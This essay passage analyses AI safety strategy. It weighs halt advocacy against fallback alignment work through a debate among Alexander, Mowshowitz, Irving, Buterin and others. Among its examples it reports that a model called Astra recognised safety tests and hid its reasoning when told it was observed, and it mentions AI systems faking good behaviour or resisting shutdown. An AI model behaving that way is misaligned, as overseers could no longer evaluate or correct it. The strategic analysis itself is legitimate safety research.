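Suppose people have so far put 300 years of work into advocacy and 1,200 into fallback plans (both totals are invented). Advocacy has a fifth of the total when it should have a third. Under logarithmic returns, the value of another year is its weight divided by the years already spent, which is 0.45/300 for advocacy and 0.90/1,200 for fallback work. Another year of advocacy is therefore worth twice as much as another year of fallback work. The next 300 years of work should all go to advocacy, bringing it to 600 years out of 1,800. After that, new effort should be split between the two.

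Almost any individual's contribution is too small to close the gap between the current split and the best one, so individuals should put everything into the neglected side. If fallback work is as well funded as *Plan 1 and Plan 2* claims, a small donor may do best by funding only advocacy, even though fallback work should get most of the total. A foundation big enough to close the gap by itself has to divide its money between the two.

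A person's skills can reverse the advice. If an average year of advocacy is worth twice as much as an average year of research, someone who is an average campaigner but three times as good as the average researcher should stay in research. They might still reasonably give their money to campaigns, since the value of a donation doesn't depend on the donor's skills.

The choice also depends on how others react. Suppose two donors have $50 million each. The pessimist puts F at 0.05 and wants 47 percent of the total to go to advocacy, while the optimist puts F at 0.80 and wants 5 percent to go there. The optimist gives nothing to advocacy because it already gets more than 5 percent. The pessimist can therefore get exactly the split they want by giving it $47 million. Each donor spends all or nearly all of their money on one side, although together they fund the two sides almost equally.

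Now a third donor arrives with $10 million. If the money goes to advocacy, the pessimist moves some of their own money to fallback work, and advocacy ends up with $51.8 million. If it goes to fallback work, the pessimist gives all $50 million to advocacy, so the newcomer's choice changes advocacy's total by less than $2 million. Small donors therefore benefit from knowing who would otherwise have filled the gap and how quickly that funder adjusts. When funders adjust slowly or not at all, as many do, the newcomer's choice keeps most of its effect.

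### What has to come early

The best split this year may differ from the best split over the whole period. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why some work is worth more early and some late. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong kind of machine. He thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

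Early work is better when it corrects the course of later work, improves people's lasting abilities or brings in more people. An hour of movement building might eventually produce a hundred hours of other work. Starting early also makes sense for work with serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

Ord was writing when surveys of experts put human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, two years away, so growth loses much of its advantage. If the effort gained from an hour of recruiting compounds at 30 percent a year, it reaches 190 hours after 20 years but only 1.7 after two. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay direct work, since researchers can now study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones.

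Serial depth still matters, and it affects advocacy more than people may expect. Engineers have to design inspection equipment, build it, let hostile experts attack it and then convince two governments to trust it. These steps have to happen in order, so extra money at the last moment cannot get them all done at once. Public persuasion can start later, and perhaps should, because its effects fade. Cook guessed that influence over AI development loses half its value in 2.8 years, while research loses only about 3 percent a year. At that rate, about 61 percent of the influence a campaign wins now would be left at the end of 2028, and 8 percent after ten years.

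Cook also guessed that influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it, so that a dollar bought only 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015. This favors spending early and has to be weighed against the reason to spend late. He said he took at least five minutes over each of these guesses, and sometimes only five, so they are mainly useful for identifying which facts a campaign planner would want to know.

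How quickly to spend is a separate question from what to spend on. Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3 percent. Both ends of that range assume that alignment is hard, with the highest rate for a median advanced AI date of 2030 and the lowest for 2050. Their budget is out of date because it was based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. Their advice to spend quickly when time is short does not depend much on the size of the budget.

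Cotton-Barratt gives a further reason to favour work that pays off soon. If advanced AI comes early, people will have done less work on the problem, so each year of work counts for more. He compares AI within 20 years (S) with AI 20 to 70 years away (L). The relative value of another year of work on the early case is:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Here p is the chance of facing the case, n is how relevant present work is to it, and r is the total work it will receive. A handful of researchers gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made early-case work about 3.3 times as valuable as later-case work, even though the early case was much less likely. In another version of the model, where each piece of work attracts more work later, later-case work was about 50% more valuable.

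Cotton-Barratt's dates are out of date, but the same reasoning applies to shorter periods. Suppose that AI able to take over is equally likely to arrive by the end of 2028 or during the 2030s, and that people will have done 3,000 years of work in the early case and 15,000 in the late one. Another year of work that helps in the early case is five times as valuable as a year that helps only in the late one. This favours control measures and treaty texts over plans to found new institutes. It does not favour campaigning over alignment research or the reverse, since people doing either can choose quick projects or slow ones. Ord has since told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though uncertainty about the date still calls for a balanced portfolio.

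### What should change the split

Circumstances will change before the matter is decided. The table uses the logarithmic rule to show how much some changes should affect advocacy's share.

| Change from the base case | Advocacy's share |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| The odds of a halt double to 20% | 36% |
| Survival without a halt looks likelier (F = 0.60) | 22% |
| Survival without a halt looks less likely (F = 0.20) | 42% |
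| Halts look likely to end before researchers solve alignment (H = 0.63) | 20% |
| An incident triples what a doubling of advocacy adds | 60% |
| A halt can no longer come in time | 0% |

The odds of a halt matter as little here as they did for the break-even ratio, and doubling them would justify moving only three percent of the total effort. An incident that makes politicians willing to listen matters much more because it raises the return on each year of advocacy.

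When such changes occur, money is easier to redirect than people. A donor can redirect a grant within weeks, but an alignment researcher can't become a competent lobbyist that quickly. Keeping some money in reserve therefore makes sense even for a movement that spends quickly. Cook and Corlouer tested this with a "fire alarm", a signal that advanced AI is close. Being able to spend 10 percent of the money in the last six months raised their measure of success by 36 percent, and spending 20 percent over the last year raised it by 56 percent. The optimal rate of spending before the alarm also rose. These results assume that funders recognise the alarm when it comes, which is doubtful.

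Anyone who plans to switch should choose in advance a signal they can observe. Irving makes a related point about companies that promise to pause and to resume if rivals do not follow. Keeping that promise requires a company to judge ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a drawback even if the promise sounds easier to win than an unconditional pause. A funder's rule to campaign harder "when the political window opens" also depends on ambiguous evidence. The start of formal negotiations between Washington and Beijing, or a successful joint test of inspection equipment, would be a better signal.

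Learning the value of F before dividing the budget can be worth a good deal. Someone who thinks F is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.75 should give advocacy a third of the budget. If they knew which value was correct, they would give it 47 percent in one case and 10 percent in the other. Under logarithmic returns, knowing this in advance is worth about 8 percent of the budget.

Learning how well campaigns work could be worth more. Suppose doubling advocacy is equally likely to add nothing or to add twice as much as doubling fallback work. Without knowing which is true, the best share for advocacy is again one third. Someone who knew would give it either nothing or half, and that knowledge would be worth 16 percent of the budget.

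These are upper limits, because real research would leave some doubt. A study of campaigns can count the legislators who changed their minds, but it can't observe the probability of a halt rising from 10 to 11 percent. Even so, very little money goes to such studies. Cotton-Barratt noticed that the estimates he collected differed enough to turn a firm preference for early-case work into a firm preference for the opposite, and that hardly anyone had studied the quantities involved.

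### Plans that fail for different reasons

The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans in which every step has to work. It lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, including that AI abilities improve without sudden jumps and that Google devotes enough computing power to alignment when it could use it more profitably. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight held would be 43 percent. The essay recommends a set of actions that rely on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. If three independent plans each had a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 percent.

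That last figure depends mostly on the assumption that failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the example of ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but a tenth of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards are wasted effort.

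Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in ability or AI systems that learn early to fake good behaviour. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one are among the cheapest techniques, and five of the seven conditions would defeat all three. The techniques that share the fewest of these weaknesses are expensive, and companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them. The analysis is exploratory and rests on Dung and Mai's judgement, but it suggests that adding up the success rates of several popular techniques would greatly overestimate F.

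For a funder, a method's value is what it adds to the others. Suppose existing methods would work in 40 percent of the futures without a halt. A new method that works in 50 percent of those futures, including all of the same 40, adds 10 percentage points to F. A method that works in only 20 percent, independently of whether the existing methods work, adds 12, so the less reliable method is the better investment. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a tested way of training systems that don't resist.

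The case for working on both a halt and a fallback is that they seem to fail for different reasons. A halt can fail because diplomacy breaks down, and alignment can fail because of a technical difficulty, though a lack of time would make both less likely to succeed.

The formula already allows for such links, because F is conditional on no halt. Suppose alignment would succeed in 40 percent of all futures and a halt happens in 10 percent. If the two are independent, F is 0.40 and overall survival is 44.5 percent. If halts happen only in futures where alignment would have succeeded, F drops to 0.33 and overall survival to 38.5 percent. If they happen only where alignment would have failed, F rises to 0.44 and overall survival to 48.5 percent. Adding a further bonus for breadth to the right F would count the link twice.

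The value of a campaign, however, depends on which futures it is likely to change. In the earlier example, survival without a halt was 0.60 with slow AI progress and 0.20 with fast progress. If a campaign can succeed only when progress is slow, each percentage point it adds to the probability of a halt raises the probability of survival by 0.25 points, instead of the base-case 0.45. A campaign that could succeed even when progress is fast would add 0.65 points in that case. Emergency preparations for a halt may therefore be worth more than one would expect from their lower chance of success.

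*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* concludes, from Barnett and Scher's report, that building an off switch and then halting depends on the fewest conditions. The number of conditions is a poor guide, a point conceded in a footnote to the essay, because a plan's success depends on the chance that they all hold. A halt might require only that the great powers agree, the agreement lasts and researchers use the time well. If agreement is very unlikely, this short list is harder to satisfy than a long list of easy conditions.

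### Planning for the worlds one can win

People who think the situation is nearly hopeless sometimes advise the opposite, which is to assume whatever must be true for success to be possible. Jeffrey Ladish's essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* uses an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind gains nothing from limiting the damage, and should look for cards that could still win the game and play as if one will turn up.

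This is sound, within limits. In the earlier example of easy, middling and hopeless worlds, it makes sense to design the research programme for the middling world, where it does nearly all its good. Comparing the programme with a campaign still requires multiplying its benefits there by the probability of that world, 25 percent.

The mistake is failing to multiply the probabilities of a plan's assumptions. If a plan needs alignment to be fairly easy, one careful company to be in the lead and that company's government to leave it alone, and each has a 30 percent chance, the plan applies to fewer than 3 percent of futures. Each assumption may have seemed necessary when the planner made it. Ladish's essay warns against betting on a single clever scheme, and says that people without a real chance of winning should spend most of their time looking for such a chance. It allows working on one necessary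 part of a plan while doubting that the other parts will be ready.

A plan designed for one kind of world can also do harm in others. Suppose a confrontational campaign adds one point to the halt odds but disrupts safety work enough to cut F by 2 percent of its value. In a pessimistic world where F is 0.05, overall survival rises by 0.71 points, because 2 percent of such a low F is a small loss. If F is 0.75, overall survival falls by 1.25 points. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely should reject the campaign, which loses 0.27 points on average, even if they are sure that a halt matters most in the pessimistic world. At 70 percent confidence in the pessimistic world, the campaign gains 0.12 points on average.

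Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had urged people to maximise the log-odds of survival instead of hoping to win. When each option's effect on the odds is known, this advice doesn't change which option is best, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does. It can mislead when the effects are uncertain. Suppose a project is equally likely to leave humanity with a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of survival. The average is 10.5 percent, which is better than a guaranteed 10 percent, but the average log-odds are about −3.0, compared with −2.2 for the guarantee. Someone who maximised average log-odds would choose the guarantee, accepting a chance of survival half a percentage point lower in exchange for less uncertainty.

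## Where the camps disagree in the calculation

In the autumn of 2026, people who all take the danger of AI seriously disagreed about whether to urge companies, employees and countries to stop developing frontier AI without waiting for others to do the same. Scott Alexander thinks such calls do more harm than good. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, and the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a milder kind of unilateral stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Alexander's alternative on moral grounds. Much of what they wrote can be expressed as values for p, H and F, or as a campaign's effect on them, so it is possible to work out which disagreements would change the advice.

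### Alexander's case and Mowshowitz's replies

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) hopes that a global pause, his Plan A, would last for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. His Plan C, which is broader than the Plan C in *AI 2040*, is for a world in which the race continues. The companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allows. They spend that time on alignment research, then release what they hope is an aligned superintelligence just before the rivals catch up. They save their lead until AI is nearly superintelligent so that they can study it at that stage.

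Plan C works better if the careful companies are far ahead, have good alignment teams and give up their lead when the time comes. Alexander writes that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT alerted the public, but that they have now overcorrected, and that newer members of the movement do not know anyone ever took Plan C seriously.

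SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", demands that companies that take alignment seriously stop, that their employees resign even if they work on alignment, and that countries ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each must do so whether or not anyone else does. Alexander objects that people are giving up the chance to carry out Plan C for an "infinitesimal" increase in the chance of Plan A, and sometimes for no increase.

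In the formula's terms, he thinks SURA lowers F and adds almost nothing to p. His June forecasts imply a p of 0.40 and an F of about 0.77, which make the break-even ratio high. If his H is 0.90, the ratio is 0.60/0.13, or about 4.6. A campaign that lowered F by 0.1 would then have to raise p, the probability of a halt, by about 0.46 to break even.

Mowshowitz finds seven claims in the essay and answers them separately. The last column shows which part of the calculation each concerns.

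| Alexander's claim | Mowshowitz's reply | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions that help win a pause hurt the fallback | True in general, but often false of the particular actions | Cross-effect |
| A pause is best but unlikely, so many of the victories come from the fallback | True, and the strongest point | p, H and F |
| People should seek a pause and also prepare the fallback | True of the world as a whole, but not obviously of one person, one group or the margin | Average or marginal value |
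| SURA ruins the fallback to improve the chance of a pause | Extreme forms can hurt the fallback, but reasonable ones probably help it | Effect on F |
| SURA makes sense only given some mix of four beliefs: alignment is nearly hopeless in a race, racing is evil, racing uses up time, resignations help | These are important arguments, but SURA could be right even if all four were false | F, both effects, and a moral claim |
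| SURA lowers even the chance of a pause | Resigning while raising the alarm "obviously works" | Effect on p |
| SURA has become the consensus among people worried about AI | There is no consensus for pursuing only a pause | None |

Mowshowitz therefore accepts most of Alexander's account of where survival is likely to come from, but disputes how SURA would affect the chances of survival. He also thinks their practical differences are smaller than they first appear. His distinction between the aggregate and the margin matters especially for SURA, because the first person to follow its advice may have a very different effect from the hundredth.

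### Employees who resign

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The economics blogger Noah Smith describes the response in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). The announcement received 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, and said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence.

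Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so the resignation took nobody away from alignment research. Losing one researcher among thousands also makes very little difference to the lead that Plan C depends on, though Alexander could reply that it slowed a careful company and so reduced that lead. The effect on p is harder to judge, because attention alone does not produce a treaty and nobody has measured whether 170 million views brought one closer.

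A mass resignation of safety staff would have a different effect. Suppose a company employs 100 safety researchers. The first to resign with a public warning adds 0.05 points to the odds of a halt, the second adds half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, because each departure is less newsworthy than the one before. Each also lowers F by 0.01 points. In the base case (p = 0.10, H = 0.85, F = 0.40), the first resignation raises overall survival by 0.0135 points and the second by about 0.002. The third lowers it slightly, and if all 100 resign, it falls by nearly 0.8 points in total. These numbers support Alexander's view of SURA if everyone obeys it, and Mowshowitz's view of its first few successes.

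Resignations can also make companies behave better, which would raise F. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public pressure, including from staff who object or quit, has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. One reason is that companies fear losing employees who decide they are working for the bad guys. But that fear lasts only while a company still has such employees, which is another reason to expect a few resignations to do more good than a hundred.

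### Irving's conditional pause

Irving thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of unilateral stopping and admits this deep in the essay. In Irving's conditional version, a company that stops frontier training has its staff work on alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. It may also stop its smaller capability experiments. The company itself defines the pause to suit how its teams already work, and invites other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition later.

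The promise to resume limits what the company loses if nobody follows. Suppose that, without a halt, the chance of survival is 0.40 if a careful company keeps racing, and 0.60 if it pauses and its rivals do too. If the rivals don't pause, the chance is 0.36 if the company stays out of the race, because less careful companies take the lead. It is 0.39 if the company resumes after a few months, with a smaller lead but more alignment research done. An unconditional stop therefore improves the odds only if the rivals have at least a 17 percent chance of following, while a conditional pause needs only about 5 percent. If the extra alignment research fully made up for the lost lead, any chance of being followed would be enough.

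Gains of this kind belong in F, because a voluntary pause by several companies is not an enforced halt. They might also raise p. Companies that have already stopped have less reason to lobby against a treaty, and a definition of a pause that they have already tested would help treaty drafters.

Irving admits that the evidence is ambiguous, so the company may misjudge whether rivals are following. Mistakes in either direction weaken the case for a conditional pause. If the company wrongly ended its pause in three out of ten cases where rivals would have followed, it would need a 7 percent chance of their following instead of 5 percent. If it failed to notice that rivals were still racing in half the cases where they were, and so stayed paused, it would need 11 percent. Both figures are below the 17 percent needed for an unconditional pause, so a conditional pause is still better in this example,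 even with either of these errors. A pause with a fixed end date would require less judgement, but rivals could wait for it to end.

Companies have given little sign that they would do any of this. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that after OpenAI briefly paused its biggest training run, safety testers found that its new model, Astra, could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has also included a conditional rule, but one that lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

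The same evidence weakens Alexander's case against SURA. Plan C requires a company to give up its lead when the lead is most valuable. Suppose doing so would raise the chance of survival by 15 points, and the company has a 40 percent chance of doing it. Plan C then contributes 6 points to F, and a campaign that ruined it would have to add about 12 points to the chance of a halt to make up for the loss. If the company has only a 10 percent chance of doing it, Plan C contributes 1.5 points and the campaign has to add only about 3. However, Alexander may not have OpenAI in mind, and he counts making sure that companies will give up their lead as part of the work Plan C needs.

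### Countries that slow down alone

A country that stops alone risks handing the lead to a rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following them. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaked secrets.

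If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in ability requires several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China.

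This evidence supports heavy restrictions much more than a ban, although SURA's third demand covers both. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would eventually catch up. They might take longer than seven months without new American models to follow, but the United States would have no lead left to use for safety. Pacing by one country may therefore lower F very little or even raise it, while an unconditional national stop could still lower it considerably.

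### Each camp's inputs

Few of the people in this dispute have published numbers, so most of the values below are inferences from their words.

Alexander's p and F come from his June forecasts, although the pause he had in mind was looser than a strict halt. He says only that a pause gives the best chance of survival, so H = 0.90 is inferred.

Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably will not happen, which fits any p below 0.50. He is very uncertain about F. He respects the view that alignment is nearly hopeless in a race but is not fully convinced by it. His *Being Against Handoverism* gives another reason for pessimism. "Handoverism" means planning to let AI systems take charge, and the only way he knows to keep them from taking charge without a result at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, F is low even where alignment succeeds. H would be lower too, unless the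 halt lasted or somebody used the time to find a better plan.

MIRI's position comes second-hand from the alignment researcher Seth Herd, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a comment on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. He says its staff think catastrophe is about 99 percent likely and know that trying to shut down AI development will probably fail, but regard it as the least hopeless strategy. If catastrophe is 99 percent likely, overall survival, V, is 0.01, and the halt route's contribution, pH, cannot be larger than that. If H is 0.85, p can be at most 1.2 percent. Someone who gives a lasting halt a 10 percent chance can believe in 99 percent doom only if H is 0.10 or less, which would make the halt barely worth having. With p = 0.01 and H = 0.85, F is about 0.002. MIRI's staff may be less pessimistic now.

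Irving's argument does not turn on particular values of p, H and F, so the table gives him those of the base case.

Alexander and Mowshowitz give the direction of a campaign's effects but not their size, so the sizes in the table are invented. The effect on F is a percentage of F, because a campaign cannot remove more fallback survival than there is. For the MIRI-style camp, the table uses Alexander's effects to test whether that camp's recommendation still holds. Irving's column is about a campaign for conditional pauses, and the other three are about SURA.

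| | Alexander | Mowshowitz | Irving | MIRI-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt odds (p) | 0.40, stated | 0.20, inferred | 0.10, inferred | 0.01, inferred |
| Halt survival (H) | 0.90, inferred | 0.85, inferred | 0.85, inferred | 0.85, inferred |
| Fallback survival (F) | 0.77, close to stated | 0.30, inferred | 0.40, inferred | 0.002, inferred |
| Break-even ratio | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Effect on halt odds | +0.1 points, "infinitesimal" or none stated | +0.5 points, direction stated | +0.1 points, inferred | +0.1 points, assumed |
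| Effect on F | −1%, direction stated | +0.5%, direction stated | None, inferred | −1%, assumed |
| Change in overall survival | −0.45 points | +0.40 points | +0.05 points | +0.08 points |

People at the leading laboratories are often more hopeful than any of these camps. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". F also covers futures in which companies and governments make the wrong choices, so Amodei's claim is not an estimate of F. If the right choices give a 95 percent chance of survival, the wrong ones give 50 percent, and the two are equally likely, F is 0.725, close to Alexander's figure. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

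### Swapping one input at a time

We can see which disagreements matter by replacing one input in each camp's calculation with another camp's value, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the camp's recommendation changes.

| Camp | View of the campaign | Swaps that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Oppose | F from the MIRI-style camp, or the effect on F from Mowshowitz or Irving |
| Mowshowitz | Support | None |
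| Irving | Support | The effect on F from Alexander |
| MIRI-style | Support | F from any other camp |

Swapping one camp's value of p or H for another's changes no one's recommendation. Alexander would still oppose SURA if he thought a halt had a 1 percent chance instead of 40, and the MIRI-style camp would still support it if it raised its estimate from 1 percent to 40. The camps' different estimates of how much SURA would raise the odds of a halt don't change the recommendations either. Alexander would oppose it even if he expected an increase of half a percentage point, as Mowshowitz is assumed to.

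Alexander and MIRI reach different conclusions because they disagree about fallback survival (F). With his other inputs fixed, Alexander should support SURA only if F were below about 13 percent. The MIRI-style camp can accept everything he says about the damage to Plan C, since it thinks there is almost no Plan C to damage. For this camp, a campaign that raised the odds of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point would be worthwhile even if it destroyed two fifths of F. Alexander is therefore right that the belief that the race is nearly hopeless is one of the main reasons for supporting SURA.

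Mowshowitz's position shows that it is not a necessary one. If SURA raises both p and F, anyone who thinks a halt is safer than a race should consider it helpful, however likely they think either one is. If it lowers both, as Alexander's sixth claim implies, they should all consider it harmful. The two writers could swap their estimates of p, H and F without either changing his advice. They would do better to argue about particular campaigns and how these affect safety work inside companies.

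Mowshowitz's support for SURA appears to survive these effects, but their sizes are invented, so that result should not carry much weight. With Alexander's effect on F, his gain shrinks from 0.40 points to less than 0.04, and if SURA lowered F by 2 percent instead of 1, he would have to oppose it. The direction of the effect on halt odds matters more than its size. If the campaign lowered p by a tenth of a point, both Irving and the MIRI-style camp would have to oppose it.

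The odds of a halt do matter for the choice between ordinary halt advocacy and fallback work. The table applies the two logarithmic rules for dividing effort, assuming both kinds of work are equally strong.

| Inputs | Advocacy's share, returns in points | Advocacy's share, returns in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 18% | 23% |
| Mowshowitz | 41% | 34% |
| Irving | 33% | 16% |
| MIRI-style | 46% | 81% |

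If effort shifts log-odds, Alexander's share for advocacy falls from 23 percent to under 1 percent when he adopts a p of 0.01, and the MIRI-style camp's share falls from 81 percent to under 1 percent when it adopts his F. No camp's own inputs give all the effort to one side. Someone who wants to abandon fallback work entirely must also believe that it hardly changes F, which is roughly what Soares and Yudkowsky think of alignment research by humans at their present level of intelligence.

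Some of these differences may shrink with discussion. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Seth Herd and a LessWrong user called cousin_it debated nearly the same question at length. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in reply to each other until both were willing to stop. Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together. Two volunteers who enjoy debating each other are not a fair sample of the movement, but the SURA dispute took place in public, where it is harder to change one's mind.

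### Whether a halt would ever end

All four camps think a halt would improve the odds. People who reject that assumption disagree with the camps about H, and swapping in their value for H does reverse the recommendation.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would probably end AI progress for good, and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On this account only two forces drive AI forward. One is the steady fall in the cost of computing known as Moore's law, and the other is a huge rise in investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would scare investors away, and restarting would be hard.

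The AI researcher Katja Grace holds almost the opposite view. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations will not forget about it. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous, so she would probably expect campaigns to do less damage to F than Alexander does.

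If a permanent halt counts as a complete loss, a halt in the base case is worth having unless the chance that it never ends exceeds 53 percent. That limit is 14 percent with Alexander's inputs and over 99 percent with the MIRI-style inputs. The fear of a permanent halt is therefore a serious objection to Alexander's first choice, the global pause, but almost irrelevant to MIRI's first choice.

Grace's argument is stronger, partly because wolajacy concedes that Moore's law would continue after investors left. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 20 years, which a university could afford. A loss of investment might therefore delay AI for decades, but stopping it permanently would require enforcement.

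### Building such systems as a wrong in itself

Some critics of Alexander object to more than his estimates. They think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever the result of the calculation. Their objection reflects deontology, the view that some acts are wrong regardless of their results. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but that racing to superintelligence looks rather evil by this standard.

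Ben Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful for a similar reason. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) responds to analogies Alexander offered to justify supporting the less bad of two companies in a race towards extinction. The argument is that the race will go ahead anyway, so it is better for the more careful company to win. Many people reject this reasoning in other cases. For example, a doctor who thinks executions are wrong may refuse to assist at one, even knowing that a clumsier doctor will step in.

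The best reply is that a strict ban on risking everyone's lives would forbid far too much, including ordinary research into viruses, which carries a tiny chance of a worldwide disaster. The ban therefore needs a threshold, and setting one requires the same kind of risk estimates that the calculation uses. But this reply does not help AI companies much. Hubinger, who works at one and thinks it is trying its best, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. It is hard to think of a reasonable threshold that would allow a risk that high.

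Even if companies have such a duty to stop, persuading them to do so may not be the best use of a donor's next million dollars. A person could believe that every frontier company is acting wrongly and still find that campaigning against them achieves nothing. It is also unclear whether the duty covers alignment researchers inside the companies, as SURA assumes. These researchers do not build more capable systems themselves, but their work may help their employers do so.

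Accepting the objection removes some options, but the calculation can still rank the rest. Suppose that a year of alignment research adds 0.2 points to F if the researcher works at a frontier company and 0.1 points anywhere else, while a year of halt advocacy adds 0.3 points to p. The researcher should take the job at the company, since 0.3/0.2 is 1.5, which is below the base-case ratio of 2. If the researcher rules that job out on moral grounds, the alternative to advocacy is research elsewhere, which raises the ratio to 3, so the researcher should campaign even though p, H and F have not changed.

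### Buterin's test of everyone acting the same way

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) judges Plan C by a principle he learned from Alexander's writing, that people should treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He claims only medium confidence in his argument. Alexander once distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that serve both sides equally well, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C is the second kind, because it begins with careful companies widening their lead as much as they can, and any company can race while believing itself to be the careful one. He thinks Plan C and cruder, more nationalistic calls to win the race share the same basic argument, that AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate.

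A small example shows how the reasoning can go wrong. Suppose three companies each believe they are the most careful. Each expects that speeding up would add 3 percentage points to the chance of survival, because it would be in front, and subtract 2, because everyone would have less time. Each therefore expects a net gain of 1 point. But if all three speed up, none gains ground on the others, and the shorter time lowers the chance of survival by 6 points. A company that assumed the others would not speed up should change its mind if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 7 chance that all three are reasoning the same way.

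Part of Buterin's objection can therefore go into the calculation as a correction to F. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warns that Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused laboratories, which have to agree on a joint pause at the end. If such a pause would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and years of racing against each other cut the chance of agreement from 50 to 20 percent, F falls by 6 percentage points.

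In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He acknowledges some risk that those companies will fail to agree. This answers the charge that he prefers a race, but under Plan C the second kind of pause can do much good only if the careful companies are already well ahead, and they must race to get that lead.

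A more general reply is that a rule that would work if everyone followed it can be disastrous if only some people do. Nobody would need to lock their doors if everyone respected other people's property, but a person who stops locking up for that reason will probably be burgled. SURA has this weakness. If every company stopped unconditionally, the race would end, but if only the careful ones did, the careless ones would win. "Stop once everyone else has stopped" has the opposite problem, because nobody would go first. Irving's conditional pause largely avoids both problems, because the companies would all stop if they all followed it, and a company that found itself alone could resume.

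Someone who accepts Buterin's test as a moral rule has to compare rules instead of single acts, by estimating what p and F would be if every group in the same position adopted a given rule. A claim about one person's marginal effect is then no longer enough to justify an exception. This would somewhat weaken both Plan C and Mowshowitz's defence of individual campaigners.

Buterin would rather not rely on any one company's lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists his alternatives as open access to models, defences spread across many institutions, cryptographic checks and international oversight. International oversight could help bring about a halt. Open access would probably make a halt harder to enforce, since anyone who has downloaded a capable model can keep developing it, so it may raise F but lower p.
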